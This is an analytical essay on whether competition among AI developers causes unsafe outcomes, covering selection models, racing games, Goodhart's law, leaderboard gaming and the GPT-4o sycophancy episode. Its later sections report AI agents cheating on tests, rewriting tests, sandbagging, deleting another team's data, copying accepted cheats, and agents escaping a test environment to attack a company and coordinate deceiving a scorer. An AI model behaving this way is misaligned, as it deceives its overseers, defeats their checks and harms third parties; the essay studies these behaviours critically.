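When v doubles, either T must halve or m must double. A check that was adequate last year can therefore be inadequate this year, even if nobody has become more careless.

METR's own work illustrates the delay. On November 5, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This opinion came 113 days after the date it concerned, or more than seven months' worth of progress at twice the earlier pace. A review could be faster, since METR did this one as part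 of a larger assessment. That assessment drew on about 11 weeks of access to company data, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

AI can shorten some checks. A company can run automated tests on more computers, but it can't shorten the months needed to observe how people use a model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so some checks may need more time than before.

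A company with no rivals could wait for the result, though it might be too impatient to. In the example above, if Alder skips one 20% improvement while Birch makes it, Alder's share falls from 50% to 45%, and a firm that keeps waiting may eventually lose its place in the market to faster ones. But if both firms wait four months, each keeps its 50% share, and their customers get the same improvement four months later.

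## Can competition produce a bad outcome that nobody chooses?

In the races described so far, somebody always decides to speed up, spend more or skip a test. A selection effect can make an industry riskier without any such decision. If companies that take more risk grow faster, they will make up more of the industry each year.

Selection requires three things. The members of a population must vary in some trait. Each generation must resemble the last, because members survive, reproduce or copy one another. And the trait must affect how fast its carriers grow or spread. Companies and computer programs can meet these conditions, just as animals can.

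### Careful and careless firms

Suppose careful firms have 90% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while careless firms have the other 10% and grow by 30%. Suppose also that no firm changes its policy.

| Year | Careful firms' share | Careless firms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% |
| 30 | 6% | 94% |

No firm stopped being careful, though someone who looked only at the first and last rows might think that most had. The careful firms grew to 6.7 times their original size over the 20 years.

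The replicator equation gives the speed of such a change. If x is a type's share of the population, f is its growth rate (its "fitness") and F is the average growth rate of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(f − F)

In words, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits the equation to papers by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. For yearly steps, one also divides this difference by the average growth factor. In the first year of the example, the market grows by 12%, so careful firms grow 2 percentage points slower than average and their share falls by 0.9 × 0.02 / 1.12, or 1.6 percentage points. By year ten, careless firms have pulled the average up to 17.4%, and the careful share is falling by about 4 points a year.

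The Price equation, named after the scientist George Price, separates this kind of change from changes of policy. Give each firm a score z, which is 1 if the firm is careful and 0 if it is careless. If larger firms count for more, the average score is the careful firms' share of the market. Let w be a firm's growth factor divided by the average growth factor. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

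The first term, which Gardner (2020) calls selection in *Price's equation made clear*, is the covariance between growth and carefulness. It is negative when careful firms grow more slowly. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, is the average change in the firms' own scores, weighted toward firms that grew more.

In the first year of the example, the selection term is −1.6 points and the transmission term is zero. If 5% of the careful firms, measured by size, become careless during the year, the transmission term becomes −4.4 points and the careful share falls by 6 points in total. Nearly three quarters of that fall comes from firms' decisions. A prisoner's dilemma between firms works through the transmission term, because it gives them a reason to change what they do.

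The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict which firms will grow. Gardner reports that some critics compare it to a footballer's stock answer that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. The equation is also useful for testing whether selection is present. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait, so there is no selection if all firms are equally careful or if being careful has no effect on growth.

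### Selection with and without a dilemma

The careful and careless firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If every firm became careless and the growth rates stayed the same, every firm would grow by 30% a year. This would not hurt the firms, although it might hurt their customers or bystanders.

Wilberg's evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, in which random pairs play and then reproduce according to their payoffs, adds a dilemma to the selection. With Alder's and Birch's payoffs, if a share x of the population tests its models, a tester earns 3x on average and a skipper earns 3x + 1. Skippers always earn 1 more, so under the replicator equation the testers' share changes at the rate

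dx/dt = −x(1 − x)

This is negative unless x is 0 or 1. A population made up entirely of testers stays that way only until the first skipper appears. The average payoff is 1 + 2x, so it falls from 3 to 1 as the testers disappear. In the market example, by contrast, average growth rises as careless firms take over.

Memory can reverse this result. Suppose that after each round, a pair has a 90% chance of playing again, so pairs play ten rounds on average. Some firms play tit for tat, which means they test in the first round and then copy what their partner did in the previous round. The other firms always skip. Two tit-for-tat firms earn 30 each, and two skippers earn 10 each. When a skipper meets a tit-for-tat firm, the skipper earns 13 and the tit-for-tat firm earns 9. Tit for tat spreads once more than about 5.6% of firms use it. Below that level, it dies out because its users meet each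 other too rarely.

Dealing with only a few neighbours can also help, because cooperators can then form clusters and mostly benefit one another. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, give a simple rule from earlier models, under which cooperation can take over if the benefit of a cooperative act exceeds the cost of cooperating with all of one's neighbours. A test costs Alder 1 and is worth 3 to Birch, so testing would spread only if each firm had fewer than three neighbours. Experiments with people seem to confirm the rule but not its assumption that people imitate whichever neighbour is doing best.

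Clusters offer little protection if the harm reaches everyone. Careful firms can refuse to deal with a careless one, but a catastrophe it causes would still harm them.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The population could consist of AI systems instead of firms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

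Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI agents will meet the three conditions for selection. Agents will vary, because an army, a company and a private user want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier models or at least reuse their designs and training data. And some agents will spread more than others, because people will adopt agents that are useful, but also agents that only seem useful or are hard to switch off.

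Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning systems replaced such programs because they perform better and can do more, even though their makers understand them less well.

The three conditions establish that some selection will occur, but not that it will be strong. Hendrycks agrees, and says that anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, with few different agents and little competition. It is also unclear how natural this selection is, since people decide which AI systems to build, buy and copy. Hendrycks replies that competition determines most of these decisions, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection.

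This reply makes the first premise easier to accept but the second harder. If people's purchases are part of the selection, AI will evolve towards whatever buyers reward and regulators allow, which may include honesty and obedience. Hendrycks includes car designs in his list of things that evolve, and notes that regulations can affect which of them succeed.

The main support for the second premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. In Hendrycks's version for AI, one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better. But a customer may not want an agent that breaks rules whenever nobody is looking, since it might cheat the customer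 too. The second agent has an advantage only if customers can't tell the two apart or don't care about the difference.

Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks explains why people should not count on it here:

- Animals and people help those who can return the favour, but people may have nothing to offer a far more capable AI. Humans seldom cooperate with ravens, for the same reason.
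- Animals help their relatives, and AI systems will resemble one another much more than they resemble humans.
- Groups that cooperate can beat groups that do not, but a group of AI systems might do better without any human members.
- More intelligent agents might be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, if those truths are good for humans, and if AI systems choose to act on them.

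The first three points apply mainly to a world where AI no longer depends on people. Until then, people have a lot to offer an AI system because they decide whether to run and copy it.

The second premise is also strong partly because its definition of "selfish" is broad. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is. So does an AI that is generous to other AI systems but not to people. Selfish AI in this sense may be almost certain, but it need not deceive anyone or resist being switched off. It could still do great harm through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

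*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. A model would need a figure for how much faster selfish systems spread than others, which Hendrycks does not give.

### Developers who copy success

A formal evolutionary model of AI developers, rather than AI systems, already existed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of W steps towards supremacy in some field of AI. A safe developer pays a cost c at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. Each step earns a benefit b, which rivals share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability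 p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also risks being found out at each step, and if it is, it earns nothing for that step.

Developers race in pairs, and each follows one of three strategies, which are to always be safe, to always be unsafe, or to play tit for tat. Developers tend to copy those that earn more, so they change their policies, unlike the careful and careless firms. Selection therefore acts on strategies, which spread or die out as developers adopt or drop them.

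Han and colleagues find that the results depend on how near the finish is. In the early regime, supremacy is close and the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Take half of the prize, divided by W, as the unit of payoff per step. Two safe developers then earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p) each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 2s(1 − p), and the safe one earns nothing. Developers are better off if everyone is safe when

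p > 1 − 1/s

But safety spreads only if it does better on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Chance of a setback | Strategy that spreads | Better for developers if all choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
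| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the middle row the dilemma zone. Within it, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of a setback is up to 67%, and a stag hunt when it is between 67% and 78%. In the stag hunt, copying still tends to lead the population to the worse equilibrium, because being unsafe is the better choice against a rival of unknown type. With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears. A single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

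In the late regime, supremacy is so far off that the earnings at each step matter more than the prize. Safe developers and those using tit for tat then usually take over, sometimes even when all developers would earn more by taking risks. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, as in one of the paper's settings, and a 50% chance that each unsafe step is exposed, the payoffs imply that safety spreads however small the chance of a setback. Yet when that chance is below 33%, developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

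That advice is based only on the developers' own payoffs. In the basic model, an unsafe developer that has a setback loses its earnings, and in an extension the other racers share the loss. Neither version includes losses to anyone outside the race. If a setback could injure the public, a 30% chance of one would hardly be a reason to encourage unsafe development.

In Han's model, any developer may race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, so that developers compete only with those they are linked to. When everyone has the same number of links, as on a grid, little changes. When a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common in both regimes. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence all developers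 by concentrating on a few. But their simulations use between 100 and 1,024 developers, so they resemble the wider technology industry more than the small group at the frontier.

### How fast does selection work?

Selection among frontier developers will probably be weak over the next few years. In the market example, careless firms take 13 years to gain a majority, even though they grow three times as fast as careful ones. Real companies can change their safety policies in weeks. Chance also matters more in a small group. If only one of five companies is careless, a single lawsuit or failed product could eliminate carelessness from the group. The transmission term should therefore usually be much larger than the selection term, so the incentives behind companies' decisions matter more than their growth rates.

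Selection among versions of a model can be much faster because, as Hendrycks points out, the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. If the 13 periods in the market example were weeks instead of years, the majority would change hands in three months.

Selection can also be harsher when a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps only a few. Suppose 10% of versions flatter their users, and testers' ratings make a flattering version twice as likely as the others to survive each round. If the developer makes equal numbers of copies of the survivors, flattering versions go from 10% of the total to 64% after four rounds. This can happen without any engineer wanting flattery. But someone chose to rely on the ratings and could add a test for flattery. The careful firms in the market example don't have that option, because no one decides which firms may grow.

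### Does real competition leave slack?

Critics of Alexander's essay argue that competition is seldom as fierce as the trap requires. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz traces the despair to an instinctive belief that companies must make any sacrifice that would make them more competitive. This belief assumes perfect competition, at least in the long run. Mowshowitz responds that sellers do not keep putting poison in the coffee, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and most employers pay more than the minimum wage.

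The blog Nintil makes a similar case. Economists define perfect competition so that a company can only maximize its profit, but real companies have room to pursue other aims without going under. They also have to satisfy workers and customers, whose values limit what a company can profitably do. Rivals can even stop competing. PayPal's staff often worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com, until the two companies merged in 2000.

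Nintil adds that companies can learn from one another and look ahead, while evolution has no foresight. People could notice an approaching asteroid and act, for example, but evolution could not. This is a good reason to doubt that companies must end up like Alexander's rats, but learning does not always make things better. The developers in Han's model also learn from one another, and in the dilemma zone they learn to be unsafe.

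Alexander replies that slack may be temporary, a position Wilberg defends in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. A dead whale that sinks to the sea floor provides plenty of food for a while, but hunger returns once the animals have eaten it. Wilberg argues that examples of cooperation refute Alexander only if the critics also show that the cooperation does not depend on a temporary surplus. Modern prosperity, for instance, depends partly on fossil fuels that took millions of years to form.

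A prediction that slack will end at some unknown time is hard to test, but the replicator equation shows what that time depends on. Suppose again that careful firms start with 90% of the market and careless firms grow by 30% per period.

| Growth of careful firms per period | Periods until careless firms have a majority | If a period is a year | If a period is a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 13 years | 3 months |
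| 25% | 56 | 56 years | 13 months |
| 29% | 285 | 285 years | 5.5 years |

A company that gives up one percentage point of growth for the sake of its values can therefore remain important for centuries. Much of the decency that Mowshowitz and Nintil describe may reduce growth only slightly, and some of it may not reduce growth at all, because customers and workers reward it. But if AI agents run companies and revise their methods every week, the same small sacrifice could matter within a few years. Slack could then shrink even if resources remained plentiful.

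The Chinese company Moonshot recently made a sacrifice of this kind when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison on December 3, about six weeks after its release. If competition always forced companies to sacrifice everything else, a rival that kept its model's hacking skills should have overtaken Moonshot.

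The most likely explanation is that few customers choose a model for its ability to hack, so the covariance between that ability and a model's success is close to zero. The sacrifice was also partial, since the previous model had scored only 33% on the same test. Six weeks is also a short time. A safety measure that made the model worse at ordinary programming would be a harder test. Selection may also continue among copies of the model. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and try to train the missing skills back in, and a version that regained them could spread among people who want to hack, even if most users never switched to it.

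## Is gaming a measure a competitive trap at all?

A developer that keeps the versions of its model that testers rate highest can end up with a model that flatters them, even if the developer has no rivals. Proxy gaming requires only a measure, which stands in for something harder to observe, and an optimiser, meaning a person, company or program that makes choices to raise that measure. A prisoner's dilemma or a Red Queen race, by contrast, needs two parties.

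Suppose Birch goes out of business and Alder takes over the whole market. Alder still can't directly observe how useful or safe its models are, so it will keep choosing between them by test scores and users' ratings. The models it picks will still tend to be worse than their scores suggest.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails. The catchers did not need to compete for this to happen. A lone catcher would have had even more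 reason to do it, because nobody else could have collected the next generation's tails.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart under pressure. Each can happen in AI development:

- *Regressional*: The measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. A developer that releases the best-scoring of several versions will usually find that it is not quite as good as its score.
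- *Extremal*: The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. An AI judge may score ordinary essays well, but a model trained for long enough to please it may start writing strange texts that the judge loves and no person wants to read.
- *Causal*: The measure and the goal usually go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Better models may give longer explanations, but training a weak model to write at length won't make its answers correct.
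- *Adversarial*: Someone with other aims exploits the measure. An AI agent that gets a reward when its code passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests, and a developer that has agreed to a limit on capabilities may train its model to do badly on the test that enforces the limit.

Only the adversarial kind requires a second party, and that party doesn't have to be a competitor. For example, the agent that rewrites the tests is working for the developer that set them.

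Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable, since no measure is exact, but a developer that knows roughly how large the errors are can allow for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the extremal kind as more alarming because a system's behaviour can change sharply, with little or no warning, once optimisation takes it outside the familiar range.

### Work that nobody measures

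Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of a job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in 1991, using a model with one employer and one worker.

Suppose an engineer at Alder is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. Alder asks for 20 hours on raising benchmark scores and 20 on looking for dangerous behaviour that no benchmark covers. Then Alder introduces a bonus for higher scores. Every hour spent looking for danger now costs the engineer part of the bonus, so the engineer spends all 40 hours on the benchmarks, and perhaps a few more. A larger bonus would make this worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if an employer needs both kinds of work and can measure only one, it may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

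Competition can strengthen the reward for gaming a measure. If customers choose models by their benchmark scores, Alder as a whole is in the same position as the engineer, and its safety work brings in no sales. But a public laboratory would also be in that position if a ministry funded it according to its scores, even if it were the only laboratory in the country.

### Choosing the best of many

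Competition can also enlarge an error that it did not create. Suppose that candidate models differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a test adds random error with the same spread. If both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest score will on average look like this:

| Candidates tested | Winner's score, above average | Winner's true quality, above average |
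|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 |

Half of the winner's lead is luck, because quality and error vary equally. This is true whether one developer tests all 100 candidates or ten developers test ten each.

Rivalry can affect how many candidates firms test. If Alder tests one model and Birch tests ten of the same average quality, Birch's top scorer will outscore Alder's model by about 22 points but be only about 11 points better. Alder then has a reason to test ten as well. Once it does, neither firm has an advantage, and both firms' scores are about 11 points too high. But their customers have gained, because both models are about 11 points better than before.

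That gain depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

Suppose one candidate in 100 has found a fault in the test that adds 100 points to its score. The top scorer among 10 candidates is then still about 10 points better than average. But the top scorer among 100 is only about 8 points better, because 63% of the time it is a model that found the fault. Alder would therefore get a better model by testing 10 candidates than by testing 100.

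### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a popular website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over about three months.

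To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

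LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The organisers pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company benefits from noise if it can publish the luckier of two results. Their better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score soon falls back. They estimate that the boost is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

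Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily.

New votes can correct for luck, but not for a lasting difference between what voters like and what makes a model useful. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to a leaderboard where people vote.

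A leaderboard is a positional contest, and wanting to be first gives companies a reason to test more versions and hide the bad results. Rivalry therefore probably made the distortion larger. But Meta would have had to choose among its 27 versions even without competitors. LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best models is good, and private testing would do that even for a company with no rivals.

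### Agents that cheat with nobody to beat

AI systems also game measures, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

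Faisal (2026) reports more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures are rough, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent with no competitor for the job was supposed to free up space in shared storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

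Competition between the developers could still matter, for instance if a rushed company leaves faults in its training tasks that teach a model to cheat. But Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet they made the seven models that cheated least. Customers want agents that do the work properly, so competition may also give developers a reason to reduce cheating.

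Gaming a measure is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

Other agents can make cheating more common without being rivals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, which could see their teammates' work. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

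Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so rejecting it gave little protection. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to look at, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. These agents copied one another, like the developers in Han's model, but some copied methods that had visibly failed.

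Agents can even cooperate to game a measure. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### What did *Moloch's Bargain* test?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the best-known experiment on AI and competitive traps, El and Zou (2025) report that language models become more successful but also more deceptive when they compete for an audience's approval. The paper calls this a race to the bottom and takes the name "Moloch" from Alexander's essay.

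They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In each task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personal histories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

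Afterwards, each trained model competed against its untrained self on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The results for text feedback were as follows:

| Task | Model | Contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
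| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou call the invented figures disinformation, but they checked only whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source, so they would miss a false claim without numbers. They also measured populist language in campaign statements, which rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose slightly for both models.

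The headline results look more dramatic than this because the abstract combines figures from different training runs. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The Llama model that gained 6.3 percentage points in its contests had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

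A 14.0% rise is also only about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the same pitches three times, flagging 18 to 26 from the untrained model and 26 to 28 from the trained one. The evidence that training made Llama's sales pitches less honest is therefore weak. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, as the number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to about 49.

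El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18%, and so did populism, by 19%. But the frequency of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

They also asked real people to compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated shoppers. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

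Whether competition caused any of this is a separate question. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model. No rival seller adapted to what the model did, and in the final contests it faced only other versions of itself, either untrained or trained by the other method. The audience did choose between two messages, so a message had to beat another to be kept. But a company with no competitors could use the same method to find its most effective advertisements, and would probably get similar results.

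El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained self and with the version trained by the other method, but both methods reward the audience's approval. Three other comparisons would help to separate the possible causes:

- *Approval without a contest.* Each simulated shopper sees one pitch and says whether they would buy the product. If training on the most successful pitches causes just as much deception, the contest between messages is unnecessary.
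- *Real rivals.* Two sellers train against each other for several rounds, while a third gets the same amount of training alone. If the two rivals become more deceptive than the lone seller, competition is adding something.
- *Training without approval.* The researchers keep one of each pair of pitches at random. If deception still rises, the extra training may simply have weakened the model's tendency to follow the instruction to be truthful.

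Real competition could also reduce deception. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product descriptions. A real competitor might expose a false claim, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish one. Until someone runs such comparisons, the experiment is better evidence about optimising for approval than about competing for it.

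El and Zou do identify a market failure, in that the public bears most of the harm when a company's AI misleads people. But this is an externality, and it would exist even if only one company sold AI.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI optimised for approval in a real product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

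OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company rates a model's answers with several reward signals and makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This information is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

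The same bias then affected the checks. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". The company had already said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

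Neither explanation mentions a competitor. Rivalry may still have played a part, perhaps by making OpenAI more anxious to please users or less willing to delay a release over a few testers' doubts. But a company without rivals would also want people to enjoy its product and use it more, and could easily make the same mistake with those buttons.

OpenAI's response is also hard to explain if competition had forced it to make the model flatter people. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm loses if it alone returns to better behaviour. OpenAI restored the old version without waiting for other companies, and promised that testers' doubts could block a release even when the measurements looked good. Competition may even have hastened the withdrawal, since users who disliked the flattery could have switched to a competitor.

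## Which mechanisms are at work when several seem to fit?

Imagining OpenAI without rivals helped to explain the GPT-4o update. We can use the same method in other cases by imagining that one feature of the situation is different and asking whether the bad outcome would go away. There are five such changes, one for each mechanism. We should first say what the harm is and who suffers it, because a change may end the harm to competitors but not to everyone else.

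### Five thought experiments

The first step is to imagine the situation without rivals. If the harm remains, competition did not create it, and proxy gaming is the most likely of the five mechanisms, as it was for GPT-4o's flattery. But a harm counts as proxy gaming only if it comes from somebody's efforts to raise a score, and some harms that remain do not. If Birch vanished, Alder would still earn 4 by skipping its test and 3 by running it, just as it does when Birch tests. Alder would therefore skip the test, and an accident could still hurt the public, which is an externality.

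The next step is to assume that the rivals are back and are guaranteed to stop. If the company would then stop too, it only needed assurance. If it would still go on, it may be in a prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, since a player in chicken also presses ahead once the others have yielded. To tell these two apart, one has to ask what the company would do if the others were certain to go on.

| If the others certainly stop | If the others certainly go on | Game |
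|---|---|---|
| Go on | Go on | Prisoner's dilemma if all prefer a joint stop to a joint race, deadlock if all prefer the race |
| Stop | Go on | Assurance game |
| Go on | Stop | Chicken |
| Stop | Stop | Harmony |

Suppose everyone competing for the same prize improves by the same amount without giving anything up. If none of them is better off, the prize depends on rank. Winning jobs on Freelancer.com is an example, since better proposals from every applicant would not create more jobs. An antelope's survival doesn't depend only on rank, because fewer antelopes would be killed if they all ran faster.

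A fourth experiment is to freeze the rivals' ability to adapt while one side keeps improving. If that side's gains now last, and the rivals' responses had been cancelling them before, it was in a Red Queen race. For example, defenders who had patched every known flaw would stay safe if attackers could never find another. Freezing rivals would not help Cotra's researchers, who have to work harder because the easy ideas are gone. In a contest for first place, a lasting gain alone is not enough to show a Red Queen race, since frozen rivals make any contest easier to win.

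Finally, suppose every current competitor refused to do the harmful thing, no matter what they lost by refusing. If less scrupulous newcomers would outgrow them and bring about the outcome anyway, selection is at work. A single newcomer that takes their place is weaker evidence, because it has made a choice and may be in a dilemma of its own. Selection requires that newcomers grow because of the harmful trait. It also matters whether outgrowing the current competitors would take months or decades.

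Several experiments can have positive results in the same case. When Alder and Birch raced to improve quality, Alder would at first have made improvements even if Birch had promised not to. Equal improvements left each firm with half the market, and Alder's larger share would have lasted if Birch had never been able to respond. The race was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, a contest for shares of a fixed market and a Red Queen race. In such cases it is useful to ask which mechanism causes most of the harm.

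Nobody can run these experiments on a whole industry, but events sometimes come close. The merger of PayPal and X.com removed a rival, and a company that delays a model on its own gives some evidence of what it will do without a guarantee that its rivals will delay too.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

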